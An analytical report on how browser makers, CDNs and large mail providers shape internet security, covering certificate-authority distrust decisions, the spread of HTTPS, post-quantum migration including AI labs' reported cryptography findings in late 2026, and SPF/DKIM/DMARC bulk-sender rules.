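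The DigiNotar case supports the browser makers, because the Dutch government vouched for certificates from a compromised server and Mozilla believed it for several days. The exception in the law would cover another breach like DigiNotar's, but it is less clear that it would cover a case like Entrust's, where the argument for removal was that the company had broken rules and fixed problems poorly, not that it had been breached. One solution is to separate encryption from identity. ETSI, the European standards body, has described a method in which a site uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and a QWAC only to display its identity. A browser maker could then distrust an issuer for encryption and still show its identity labels.

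The revised regulation came into force in May 2024 and gave the European Commission a year to choose technical standards for QWACs. As of 2026, browsers are legally required to recognise them. How much this requirement restrains the root programs depends on whether browsers can keep the two functions separate and on how regulators interpret "substantiated".

### Judges in their own cause

In a 2011 comment on Mozilla's post about DigiNotar, a reader named Ken Dawber raised the general objection that the same organisation was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". He wrote that there had been no fair trial and that innocent DigiNotar customers were suffering as a result. He wanted outside parties to decide such cases and another competent CA to run DigiNotar's operations in the meantime.

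Veditz replied that a new manager could not recall false certificates already in circulation, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would endanger far more people than removing it. He also rejected the comparison with a court, writing that DigiNotar "does not have a right to a trusted root in Mozilla products" and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

The first half of that reply is convincing, but the second half was weak even at the time, because the major browser makers all dropped DigiNotar within days, leaving hardly any other browser to choose. Rival root programs constrain each other less than one might expect. A site needs a certificate that works for all its visitors, so a CA needs the approval of all four programs, and losing any one of them is close to fatal. The other programs can still expose a bad decision by declining to copy it. With Symantec and Entrust, the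 other major programs acted too, which suggests that the complaints had substance, although agreement among four companies with similar interests is not an independent review.

The fear of losing users limits browser makers more strongly, and Grindal and colleagues think this is why Google withdrew its trust in Symantec's certificates in stages. This fear protects large CAs far more than small ones.

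Written rules and public records also help. CAs file their incident reports in Bugzilla, a public database that Mozilla runs, so outsiders could read the evidence against Entrust before Google acted on it. Google also consults CAs when it writes its rules. The Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025) reports that Google circulated a draft policy in November 2024, received 98 comments from 19 CAs and changed the text. A second round brought 21 more comments and further changes. The draft contained the plan to separate server certificates from client ones, but Google had sent it to the CAs in its root store, so the mail operators and other businesses that used client certificates had to rely on those CAs to speak for them. Google still reserves decisions about its root store to its "sole discretion".

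Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers gain nothing by excluding a CA unfairly because they "do not participate in the CA market." That is not quite true of Google, which has its own CA, Google Trust Services, listed in the same paper as a supplier of certificates to Cloudflare. There is no sign that Google removed Symantec or Entrust to win their customers, and DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business while Sectigo bought Entrust's. But the next CA that Google removes from Chrome may be a competitor, and Google will still make the final decision.

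## Browsers and CDNs make encryption the default, 2014 to 2026

The root programs' rules could protect people only on sites that had certificates, and in 2014 most sites had none. HTTPS then grew from between 30% and 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to between 95% and 99% by about 2020, according to Google's count in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

Browsers had supported HTTPS since the mid-1990s. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks showed how much unencrypted traffic intelligence agencies were collecting. Engineers at Google, Mozilla and elsewhere then set out to encrypt every site, including those that handled no money or passwords. They made plain HTTP less attractive and HTTPS cheaper.

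| Date | Measure | Effect on a site |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine begins to favour HTTPS pages | Slightly better ranking |
| September 2014 | Cloudflare gives all its customers free certificates | Almost no cost for those customers |
| May 2015 | HTTP/2 becomes a standard, and browsers offer it only over encryption | Faster pages |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | Free, automated certificates for anyone |
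| April 2016 | Chrome stops giving a visitor's location to HTTP pages | Loss of a feature |
| January 2017 | Chrome labels HTTP pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | Visible warning |
| October 2017 | Chrome extends the label to HTTP pages where the visitor types anything | Visible warning |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page | Visible warning |
| Autumn 2026 | Chrome asks permission before opening a public HTTP site | Visitors may turn back |

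### Rewards and penalties

Google called the ranking signal "very lightweight" and said it affected fewer than 1% of searches. But site owners could not see how much weight it carried, so those who depended on search traffic had a reason to switch to HTTPS just in case.

Restricting new browser features to HTTPS had a security purpose of its own. If a visitor lets a page use their location or camera, an attacker who can rewrite that page on its way to the browser gets the same access. Browser makers therefore limited several features to encrypted pages, including service workers, which are scripts that a site leaves in the browser so that its pages can work offline or send notifications. A site that wanted these features had to adopt HTTPS first.

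HTTP/2 lets a browser fetch many files at once over one connection, which makes complicated pages load faster. The standard permits unencrypted use, but the makers of the main browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections. They had a technical reason, since network equipment that expected the older protocol sometimes garbled unfamiliar traffic, and encryption hid the traffic from it. Still, their decision meant that websites had to use encryption to get the faster loading.

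Chrome's labels came last and in stages. Google announced the first label in September 2016, and it took effect four months later. It applied to the pages where eavesdropping could do the most obvious damage.

### Making certificates free

On 29 September 2014 Cloudflare, a large CDN, switched on HTTPS for all its customers, including those who paid nothing. It said about two million sites supported encryption at the time and that the change would double that number. Cloudflare now serves roughly a fifth of all websites and still includes a free certificate in its basic service.

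The certificate covered only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare. If the customer's own server had no certificate, Cloudflare could fetch the page from it over plain HTTP while the visitor's browser displayed a padlock. This protected the visitor from a snooper in a café but not from one between Cloudflare and the customer's server. Cloudflare could also read the traffic, because it decrypted each request before passing it on. Many site owners thus got encryption by letting a large intermediary into the connection, which Nottingham wanted to keep within narrow limits.

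Let's Encrypt, founded by people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, let site owners do without the intermediary. Its software runs on the site's own server and proves control of the domain by placing a file that Let's Encrypt specifies at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the file and issues a certificate. The software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

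In 2006 the whole web had fewer than 300,000 certificates. By January 2017 Let's Encrypt alone had more than 20 million active ones, and in December 2025 it reported that it often issued ten million in a day. If sites renew about every 60 days, that pace implies roughly 600 million live certificates, though this estimate is based on busy days.

Aertsen (2016) blamed technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the long delay before Let's Encrypt in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, which suggests the price of a certificate was only part of the problem. In February 2017, Slashdot's *HTTPS Adoption Has Reached the Tipping Point* reported that the security researcher Troy Hunt credited both Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare with making HTTPS free and easy.

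### The web in early 2017

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) gives the best picture of the campaign midway through. The researchers worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, so they were measuring their own employers' campaign, but they also had data that outsiders lacked. Chrome and Firefox counted encrypted and unencrypted page loads on users' machines and sent back the totals. Chrome's data covered billions of page loads from everyone who had not opted out, while the standard version of Firefox sent data only from the 0.7% of users who had opted in.

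The answer depended heavily on what the browser counted. Suppose someone runs a Google search over HTTPS and reads nine results over HTTP. If they open each result in a new tab, 10% of their page loads are encrypted. If they return to the Google page after each one, the figure is about 50%, for exactly the same reading. Felt and colleagues therefore used several measures. The strictest ignored moves within a page, such as clicking from one Facebook profile to another, and gave these shares for February 2017:

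| Country | Chrome on Windows | Chrome on Android | Median Firefox user |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 57% | 67% |
| India | 58% | 54% | 65% |
| Germany | 56% | 52% | 64% |
| Brazil | 55% | 51% | 61% |
| Japan | 36% | 26% | 37% |
| South Korea | 29% | 34% | 33% |

Counting moves within a page raised the HTTPS share of American browsing on Windows from 63% to 77%, because large, complex sites like Facebook already used HTTPS. Android users did less of their browsing over HTTPS, probably because they reached Facebook and Google through apps and used the browser for smaller sites. Felt and colleagues had expected poorer countries to lag but found India slightly ahead of Germany. They could not explain the low figures for Japan and South Korea, since 75% of South Korea's hundred most popular sites supported HTTPS, close to the American 81%.

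They also tested the sites themselves. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. In a list of about a million sites, the share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months, but only 10% used it by default. (The paper's discussion gives 17%, which conflicts with its own tables.)

Felt and colleagues credited the top sites' progress to public demand and to features like service workers. They credited smaller sites' progress to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which had begun to support HTTPS for their customers. These were informed opinions, because the data didn't include sites' reasons for switching. Without a breakthrough, they expected smaller sites to need five more years, and they thought progress would have to come from "points of centralization"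 such as hosting companies, which can upgrade many sites at once.

### Warnings or free certificates?

These figures don't show how much of the rise came from warnings and how much from free certificates. Chrome's first warning label appeared only weeks before the measurements ended, so it can't have caused the earlier growth by driving visitors away. But site owners had known since September 2016 that it was coming, and some may have adopted encryption early. After 2017 the labels became stricter while Let's Encrypt kept growing, and there was no comparison group of sites that got the label without access to free certificates.

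Google's warnings and HTTPS adoption also influenced each other. Google could extend its warnings because HTTPS had spread, so both would have increased together even if the warnings had little effect.

Many sites had more reasons to switch to encryption than they needed. In the adoption model's illustrative figures, a security feature cost a site 100 and brought it a benefit of 15. Free automation that cut the cost to 10 would have persuaded the owner on its own, and so would a warning that lost the site visits worth 130. When both arrived, the site switched, and even its owner might not have known which change had been decisive.

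Other owners never made a decision, because a hosting company or CDN switched HTTPS on for them. The browser figures also depend heavily on a few companies. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) observed that most page visits used HTTPS because a minority of popular sites supported it. One decision at Facebook could change Chrome's figures more than decisions at thousands of small sites.

Google might have separated the effect of the warnings from that of free certificates by labelling a random sample of HTTP sites first, but it applied each new label to every site of the relevant type. Most plausibly, the warnings depended on the free certificates. Without them, Google would have been telling millions of hobbyists to pay a yearly fee and install certificates by hand, and would have faced the problem of constant warnings that had deterred browser makers in 2006. It is much harder to say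 how many sites would have stayed on HTTP if certificates had been free but browsers had shown no warnings.

### The last few per cent

Growth in the HTTPS share largely stopped after about 2020. Thompson, Acer and colleagues found that the biggest source of remaining HTTP traffic was private addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many people type to reach their router's settings. No CA can certify such an address, because it belongs to a different machine on every home network. Without private addresses, the HTTPS share rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows, and exceeds 99% on Android and Mac.

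Some of the remaining HTTP connections were invisible to users, because many sites still relied on the insecure redirects to HTTPS that Ozment and Schechter had described in 2006. These redirects finished before Chrome could display its "Not secure" label. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, add that users often overlook the label, and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data.

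Google responded by having Chrome try HTTPS first and ask the user before falling back to HTTP. Chrome had offered this as an option since 2022. In a trial on a small share of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week. In October 2025 Google gave a year's notice that this would become the default, and it contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic. It planned to start in April 2026 with the more than one billion users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. Chrome 154 had the warning on by default, and it began reaching desktop users on 22 September, according to 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). On 21 October Google announced that the warning now covered everyone.

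*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Google limited the prompt. Chrome exempts private addresses and does not ask again about a site the user has approved unless they stay away from it for two weeks. Users can turn the feature off. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Google says that no other browser had introduced such a prompt by default for all users.

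The prompt is a small interruption for users who rarely visit HTTP sites. But it penalizes the few public sites still on HTTP much more than the label does, because every new visitor now has to click past a warning about attackers before seeing anything.

### Who paid for it

Dave Winer, one of the first bloggers, objected in 2018 that Google did not own the web and should not make people rework sites that had run untouched for decades. Many old pages have nobody left to install a certificate, so a warning cannot make them safer and may keep readers away.

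Defenders of the labels replied that an unencrypted page can be dangerous even if its content is harmless, because anyone on the network path can change it. In 2015 a system in China that researchers named the Great Cannon inserted attack code into unencrypted web traffic. The code made the browsers of people visiting ordinary pages attack other sites, including the software platform GitHub. The owner of a small page may gain nothing from HTTPS, but its absence can still harm visitors and third parties. This is a good argument for HTTPS, but it does not answer Winer's complaint about who decides. Website owners had no more say in Chrome's warnings than in the lifetime of their certificates.

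Even with free certificates, small sites need someone to set up the renewal software, repair old links to HTTP files and notice when a renewal fails. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla write in *The State of https Adoption on the Web* that some people still see HTTPS as unnecessary or unaffordable.

Some makers of routers and other home devices kept their setup pages on unencrypted HTTP because of a browser security rule. Browsers block insecure requests from secure pages, so a manufacturer's HTTPS page could not send settings to a device on the home network over HTTP. Google has since added a permission to Chrome that lets an HTTPS page reach local devices if the user agrees.

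People with old devices sometimes lost access. Cloudflare's free certificates did not work in some browsers still in use in 2014. In November 2020 Let's Encrypt warned that about a third of Android phones would reject its certificates from 2021, because those phones no longer received updates to their root stores. It then arranged a workaround with another CA that lasted until 2024.

Encryption also stopped networks from reading traffic for good purposes as well as bad ones. In 2018 the web developer Eric Meyer taught at a school in rural Uganda with a slow, metered satellite link. A local server could once have kept copies of popular pages for the whole class, but it could not copy encrypted pages, so every student's computer had to fetch Wikipedia over the satellite. Meyer supported HTTPS and did not think the problem had an easy answer. A school can install its own root certificate on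 its machines and decrypt their traffic, but this exposes everything the students do online to whoever runs the server. HTTPS also prevented telephone companies from inserting tracking codes or advertisements into customers' traffic, as some had been doing, and this was one of its aims.

Criminals could get free certificates too, and some commercial CAs blamed Let's Encrypt for giving fraudulent sites a padlock. Let's Encrypt replied that a CA sees too little of a site to police its content. Many users thought the padlock meant a site was honest, which domain validation does not check. In 2023, Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon.

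### Replacing the encryption itself

Browser makers and CDNs are now replacing some of the mathematics behind HTTPS. When a browser connects to a site, the two first agree on a secret key for encrypting the session, a step called key exchange. The site also proves its identity with digital signatures, its own and those of the CAs behind its certificate. Both steps have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, which use calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them. No such computer exists yet, but replacing key exchange is already more urgent than replacing signatures, because a spy can record traffic now and decrypt it later, while a forged signature is useful only if it can be made by the time of the connection. In August 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, published post-quantum replacements for both steps, designed to resist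 both quantum and ordinary computers. The main ones are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

For key exchange, Chrome and Cloudflare use a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which combines an elliptic-curve method with NIST's new ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. Google turned on an early version for desktop Chrome users in April 2024. Cloudflare had already enabled it on its servers at no charge, so sites behind Cloudflare began using post-quantum key exchange with Chrome visitors without their owners doing anything.

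In autumn 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum key exchange. When it tested its customers' origin servers, fewer than one in ten supported it. The technology was the same on both links, but decisions at a few companies were enough to enable it for visitors, while each origin server's operator had to update the server's software or wait for a supplier to do it.

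The size of the gap is uncertain because Cloudflare measures the two links in different units, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out. The visitor figure counts requests, so popular sites dominate it. The other figure gives every server equal weight, whether it handles one visit a day or a million. Visitors whose browsers report a post-quantum connection also can't tell from that whether the link between Cloudflare and the site's server is post-quantum.

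Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow the gap. Cloudflare probes its customers' servers to learn which methods they support, then opens connections with the most secure one. The system handles 45 billion connections a day. It removes a delay and makes use of servers that are ready, but it can't upgrade the others. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) explains that since September customers can also check whether their own domain's traffic uses the new encryption. Changes in widely used server software may do more. OpenSSL, the encryption library behind many web servers, made the hybrid a default in April 2025, and operators get it when they next upgrade.

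The problems also resemble those of the first campaign. The public key that a browser sends for ML-KEM is 1,184 bytes long, compared with 32 for the elliptic-curve method, so the browser's opening message no longer fits in one network packet. Some servers and inspection devices were built to handle only a one-packet message, and their connections failed when Chrome changed its default. Google let companies turn the feature off for a while and left the manufacturers to fix their equipment.

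### Why certificates lag behind

Post-quantum signatures are far larger than the old ones. A connection typically involves about five signatures and two public keys, counting those in the certificates and the Certificate Transparency timestamps. With a common elliptic-curve method, each signature or key takes 64 bytes, for a total of 448 bytes. The smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA needs 2,420 bytes per signature and 1,312 per key, for a total of 14,724 bytes. Sending that much at the start of every connection would slow the web, particularly on poor mobile links.

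Browser makers have mostly settled on Merkle Tree Certificates as the remedy. A CA gathers many certificates into a batch, combines their hashes in pairs as the transparency logs do, and signs only the final hash. If the browser has already downloaded that signed hash, the site can send a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. For a million certificates, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The site also sends one key and one signature of its own, for a total of about 4,400 bytes.

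The saving depends on browsers receiving regular updates of signed hashes, so browser makers have another part of the system to run. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) promises support in Chrome, with certificates available from CAs very early in 2027. It also reports that most other major browser makers have announced support.

### December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency explained that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials said there was no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant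 encryption*). The same day, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the government's guidance in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*).

Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a second statement, with OpenAI alone. While testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now used online. The weaknesses are as old as the methods, and NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong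 sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

Outsiders cannot check the discovery, so for now they have to rely on those who have seen it, including the American government. British officials have also confirmed that the finding exists, and Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and called the matter urgent. These statements are good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but site owners cannot use them to judge how dangerous the weaknesses are or which systems to fix first. The obvious reason for secrecy is that publishing the details could help attackers before anyone had moved. But secrecy also prevents the kind of public argument over evidence that gave Symantec and Entrust at least some chance to answer Google.

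A more technical worry is that AI might also break the replacements. Anthropic recently published new results on the lattice problems behind them, which it says are unrelated to the weaknesses. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says the attacks in those papers would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing the new ones. But he allowed that AI might undermine all the hard mathematical problems together, leaving nothing to migrate to.

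The gatekeepers reacted within days. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google cited increased urgency but did not mention the AI companies' findings, so its choice of P-256 does not indicate which algorithms those findings concern.

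The replacement certificates do not have to be post-quantum. Google's own CA now steers customers towards RSA, and Let's Encrypt's elliptic-curve CA keys already use a larger, 384-bit curve, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). Google's CA therefore has to adapt too, so the rule is hard to see as a favour to Google's certificate business.

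Sites had a year's notice of the HTTP prompt but have 102 days to prepare for the P-256 rule. Some operators will have to replace certificates early, because one issued on the day of the announcement could otherwise have lasted until June 2027. Automatic renewal will help only if the CA has already moved to a key that Chrome will accept.

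## Large mail providers impose sender authentication, 2016 to 2026

Chrome can warn visitors about a website because it runs on their machines. Mailbox providers have similar power over email because they decide whether to deliver a message to the inbox, send it to the junk folder or block it. By 2016 engineers had written standards for checking a sender's address, but receivers still could not refuse all unauthenticated mail without losing too much genuine mail. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft were big enough to make senders authenticate their mail first.

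### What the three checks cover

SPF checks whether the machine delivering a message may send mail for a domain. The domain's owner lists the permitted IP addresses in the DNS. The receiving server takes the domain from the return path, the address for bounced messages, which readers seldom see, and looks for the delivering machine's address on that domain's list. As *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) explains, SPF fails when a student forwards university mail to Gmail, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list. A case study in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found that overly broad lists made it easier to forge mail that passes SPF.

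With DKIM, the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature using the matching public key from the signer's DNS records. The signature stays valid through simple forwarding but breaks if a mailing list adds a footer. DKIM doesn't require the signer's domain to match the sender address the recipient sees, so a scammer can use another domain's key to sign a message that appears to come from a bank.

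DMARC ties these checks to the visible From address. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one in that address, a match called alignment. The swindler's message fails because its valid signature belongs to the wrong domain. The bank can also use a published policy to ask receivers to reject failing messages, quarantine them (usually in the junk folder), or take no special action (a policy called "none").

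### The bulk-sender rules

In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Kumaran (2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders, arguing that attackers were hiding among large senders with badly configured systems. Yahoo backed the plan and adopted similar rules, and Microsoft followed a year later.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
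|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | February 2024 | 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Mailboxes covered | Personal Gmail | Yahoo's mail domains | Outlook.com, Hotmail, Live |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day | No published number | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Complaint limit | Below 0.1%, never 0.3% | 0.3% | No figure in the rule |

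The Yahoo figures come from Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* specifies that both SPF and DKIM must pass.

Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains toward the threshold, and a domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Bulk senders must also include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM, but Google's *Email sender guidelines* apply the 0.3% complaint limit to them too.

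Google calculates the complaint rate daily, as the share of messages delivered to the inbox that recipients mark as spam. A sender with 5,000 messages in inboxes reaches 0.3% at 15 complaints, while a club with 300 exceeds it with one. A low rate can also be misleading, because if Gmail puts nearly all of a sender's mail in the spam folder, hardly anyone sees it to complain and the rate falls towards zero. Google warns senders about this in *Postmaster Tools dashboards*.

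Google may delay or reject mail that fails authentication, or put it in the spam folder. The listed penalty for too many complaints or a missing unsubscribe option is the loss of "mitigation", Google's word for help with delivery problems. A bulk sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% gets that help back only after seven consecutive days below the limit.

Google tightened enforcement in steps. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* reported that it started with temporary errors on a small portion of non-compliant messages and planned to phase in rejections from April 2024. In November 2025 Google stepped up both temporary and permanent rejections. A bulk sender's From address currently has to match only the domain checked by SPF or the one checked by DKIM, but Google expects to require both matches eventually.

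Microsoft's timetable was less clear. Its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* say that noncompliant mail goes to the junk folder first and may later be rejected if the sender doesn't fix the problem. But according to the timeline in *What are the Microsoft Outlook sender requirements?*, Microsoft crossed out the junk-folder phase in its announcement and said it would reject such mail from the first day. A sender who relied on the policies page could have had mail rejected without a warning period.

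### What the rules changed

Kumaran reported that the 2022 requirement cut the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. Google reported that unauthenticated messages fell by a further 65%, or 265 billion, in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good practice. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from Forbes. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same traffic, Gmail users still received about 140 billion unauthenticated messages that year.

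These figures measure compliance, and the unauthenticated messages that disappeared could have been legitimate newsletters or forgeries. Google has also published a figure for harm. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, wrote that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. He credited new security features, and the ones he described were AI models, including a language model that blocked 20% more spam than before. The sender rules took effect in the same year and may have helped, but Google's figures don't separate their effect from that of the new features.

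Outside measurements support the claim that the rules changed senders' behaviour. Valimail, which sells authentication services, counted 2.5 million domains newly adopting authentication or DMARC policies in the first sixty days of 2024. MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC* cites a survey by EasyDMARC, another vendor, in which 77% of senders that had adopted DMARC in the previous year said Google and Yahoo had influenced them. Both vendors profit from the rules, but Berezin, who scans the public DNS records of the million most popular domains every day, also found a jump in adoption after the 2024 requirements (*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, 2026).

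His data also show that many senders did little. In July 2026, 458,467 of these domains had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of them asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. That share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, contains only a policy of "none", with no address for reports of forgeries.

Google had asked for a DMARC record and explicitly allowed "none", so senders complied and mostly stopped there. A "none" record doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries, and Berezin thinks it protects nobody. That is slightly overstated, since Gmail can still count a DMARC failure against a message. Domain owners have some reason to be cautious about switching to "reject", because a company that has forgotten to authorise the supplier that sends its invoices may lose them.

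### Who runs the mailboxes

In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) counted which companies receive mail for the internet's domains. A domain's DNS MX record names the server that receives its mail, but the name can mislead about who runs that server. Mail for gsipartners.com went to mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the firm's own machine but was Google's. Liu and colleagues therefore also used the certificate and greeting that each server sent. In samples they checked by hand, this method was right at least 97% of the time. Reading the names alone was right for only 40% of random .com domains with a unique MX record.

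Among 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular sites from 2017 to 2021, the share using Google for mail rose from 26.2% to 28.5%, and the share using Microsoft rose from 7.9% to 10.8%. The top five companies' combined share rose from 40.1% to 49.0%, while the share of domains with their own mail server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Among 580,537 random .com domains, which include many tiny sites, the web host GoDaddy was well ahead of Google and Microsoft.

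Berezin's newer figures are 21.8% for Google and 16.8% for Microsoft, with self-hosting down from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with Liu's because Berezin identifies mail hosts by server name. He would count gsipartners.com as running its own server, so his self-hosting figures are probably too high. The decline is more credible, since Liu and colleagues also found one. Across 30 million domains of all sizes, DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026) puts Google at only 11.97% and Microsoft at 9.60%.

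All these studies count domains, which is a poor measure of mail providers' power to enforce sender rules. They count gmail.com as one domain, although Wen puts Gmail's users at more than 2.5 billion. Google's share in these studies consists largely of organisations that pay for Workspace, and the sender rules don't apply to mail sent to Workspace accounts. A shop that emails receipts to the public probably depends on Google far more than a 22% share suggests. Toorop, in *Who is "really" running email?*, adds that many of the counted domains may receive no mail at all. The French host OVH, for example, automatically creates an MX record for every domain it registers, even if the owner wants only a website.

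In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues studied 105 million emails that had passed through at least one intermediate server, taken from the 2024 logs of Coremail, a large Chinese provider. Microsoft took part in about 70% of the routes. The sample reflects who writes to Coremail's customers, but it reveals a dependence on Microsoft that MX records miss, because a message can pass through Microsoft's servers even when neither the sender's nor the recipient's MX record points there.

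### Authenticated mail that nobody accepts

Passing SPF, DKIM and DMARC establishes which domain is responsible for a message. The receiving provider decides separately whether it wants mail from that domain. Google won't guarantee that mail from an email provider will pass Gmail's spam filters, and it doesn't accept allowlist requests from providers. It rates the reputation of domains and IP addresses as bad, low, medium or high, and Gmail nearly always rejects mail from senders rated bad or marks it as spam.

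Providers answer complaints about this by pointing out, correctly, that spammers authenticate too. A spammer can register a domain for a few dollars and publish valid authentication records the same day. Others exploit another organization's reputation. In the EchoSpoofing campaign, which Li and colleagues cite, attackers sent phishing mail through Microsoft's servers to those of the security company Proofpoint, which trusted Microsoft's addresses and passed the mail on as if its own customers had written it. The attackers averaged three million messages a day from January 2024.

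There is also a practical case for secrecy. Spammers who knew the exact formula would adjust their mail to evade it. Gmail also blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, too many for anyone to hear an appeal on each one.

The burden falls on small operators like Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, with fewer than ten domains. In a comment under Berezin's article, he wrote that Google usually marks his mail as spam and Hotmail tells him he is on a block list. He has considered a stricter DMARC policy but fears it would make delivery worse. Berezin replied that the block list was almost certainly Microsoft's internal one. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, which sometimes works for small senders and sometimes gets no reply or a canned one.

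Larger senders can also have trouble getting their mail accepted. In a 2025 comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a business reported that Outlook.com was refusing its mail for poor authentication even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user suggested that its domains were misaligned. That can't be the full explanation, because a message passes DMARC only if its SPF or DKIM domain matches the domain in its From address. Microsoft has also acknowledged on its page for senders that a problem may temporarily cause Outlook.com to reject mail from certain IP addresses at higher rates.

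These are individual complaints, and only the providers have the data to show how common wrongful refusals are. The decline in self-hosting is weak evidence of unfair filtering, since organisations also move to Google or Microsoft to save work.

A small sender who suspects a mistake has little information to work with. To protect users' privacy, Google may leave data out of its dashboards on days when a sender's volume is low. Its diagnostic tool can report that a domain sends "too little email", which a family can't easily change. Google also plans to retire the reputation dashboards. *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* explains that the grades are slow to change, hard to act on and misleading, because reputation is only one of many factors. Google has postponed the change after feedback from senders and promises more useful dashboards. For now, it offers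 to take up delivery problems only for bulk senders that meet every requirement, and Kamath's servers are too small to qualify.

### Why volume and history win

A simple calculation shows how a filter can disadvantage small senders without anyone intending it. Suppose a provider treats every new domain as if it had already sent 100 messages, 50 of them spam. After n clean messages, its estimate of the domain's spam rate is

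50 / (100 + n)

If the provider trusts senders whose estimate is 1% or lower, the domain needs 4,900 clean messages. A retailer that sends 5,000 a day could reach that number in a day, while a family that sends 20 would need 245 days. If the provider also ignores messages older than 90 days, the family never reaches 1%, because its 1,800 recent messages lower the estimate only to 2.6%. Gmail's real filter is far more complicated, and Google tells new bulk senders to increase their volume slowly, so the retailer would need more than a day. But any filter that relies on past messages will produce less certain estimates for senders who seldom send mail.

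Authentication does help small senders in one way. Before it, a receiver had to judge mail mostly by IP address, so one spammer could ruin delivery for everybody on a shared server. Gmail now also sets limits for each domain, so a domain that reaches its own limit need not delay mail from others on the server. But Gmail still limits the shared address too, and a new domain starts without a history. The easy solution is to send through a large provider that already has a good reputation, which adds to that provider's volume and leaves fewer independent servers for the filters to learn from. The same could happen wherever checkable identity feeds a private reputation score, which is why a participant in later standards work compared identifying bots with email.

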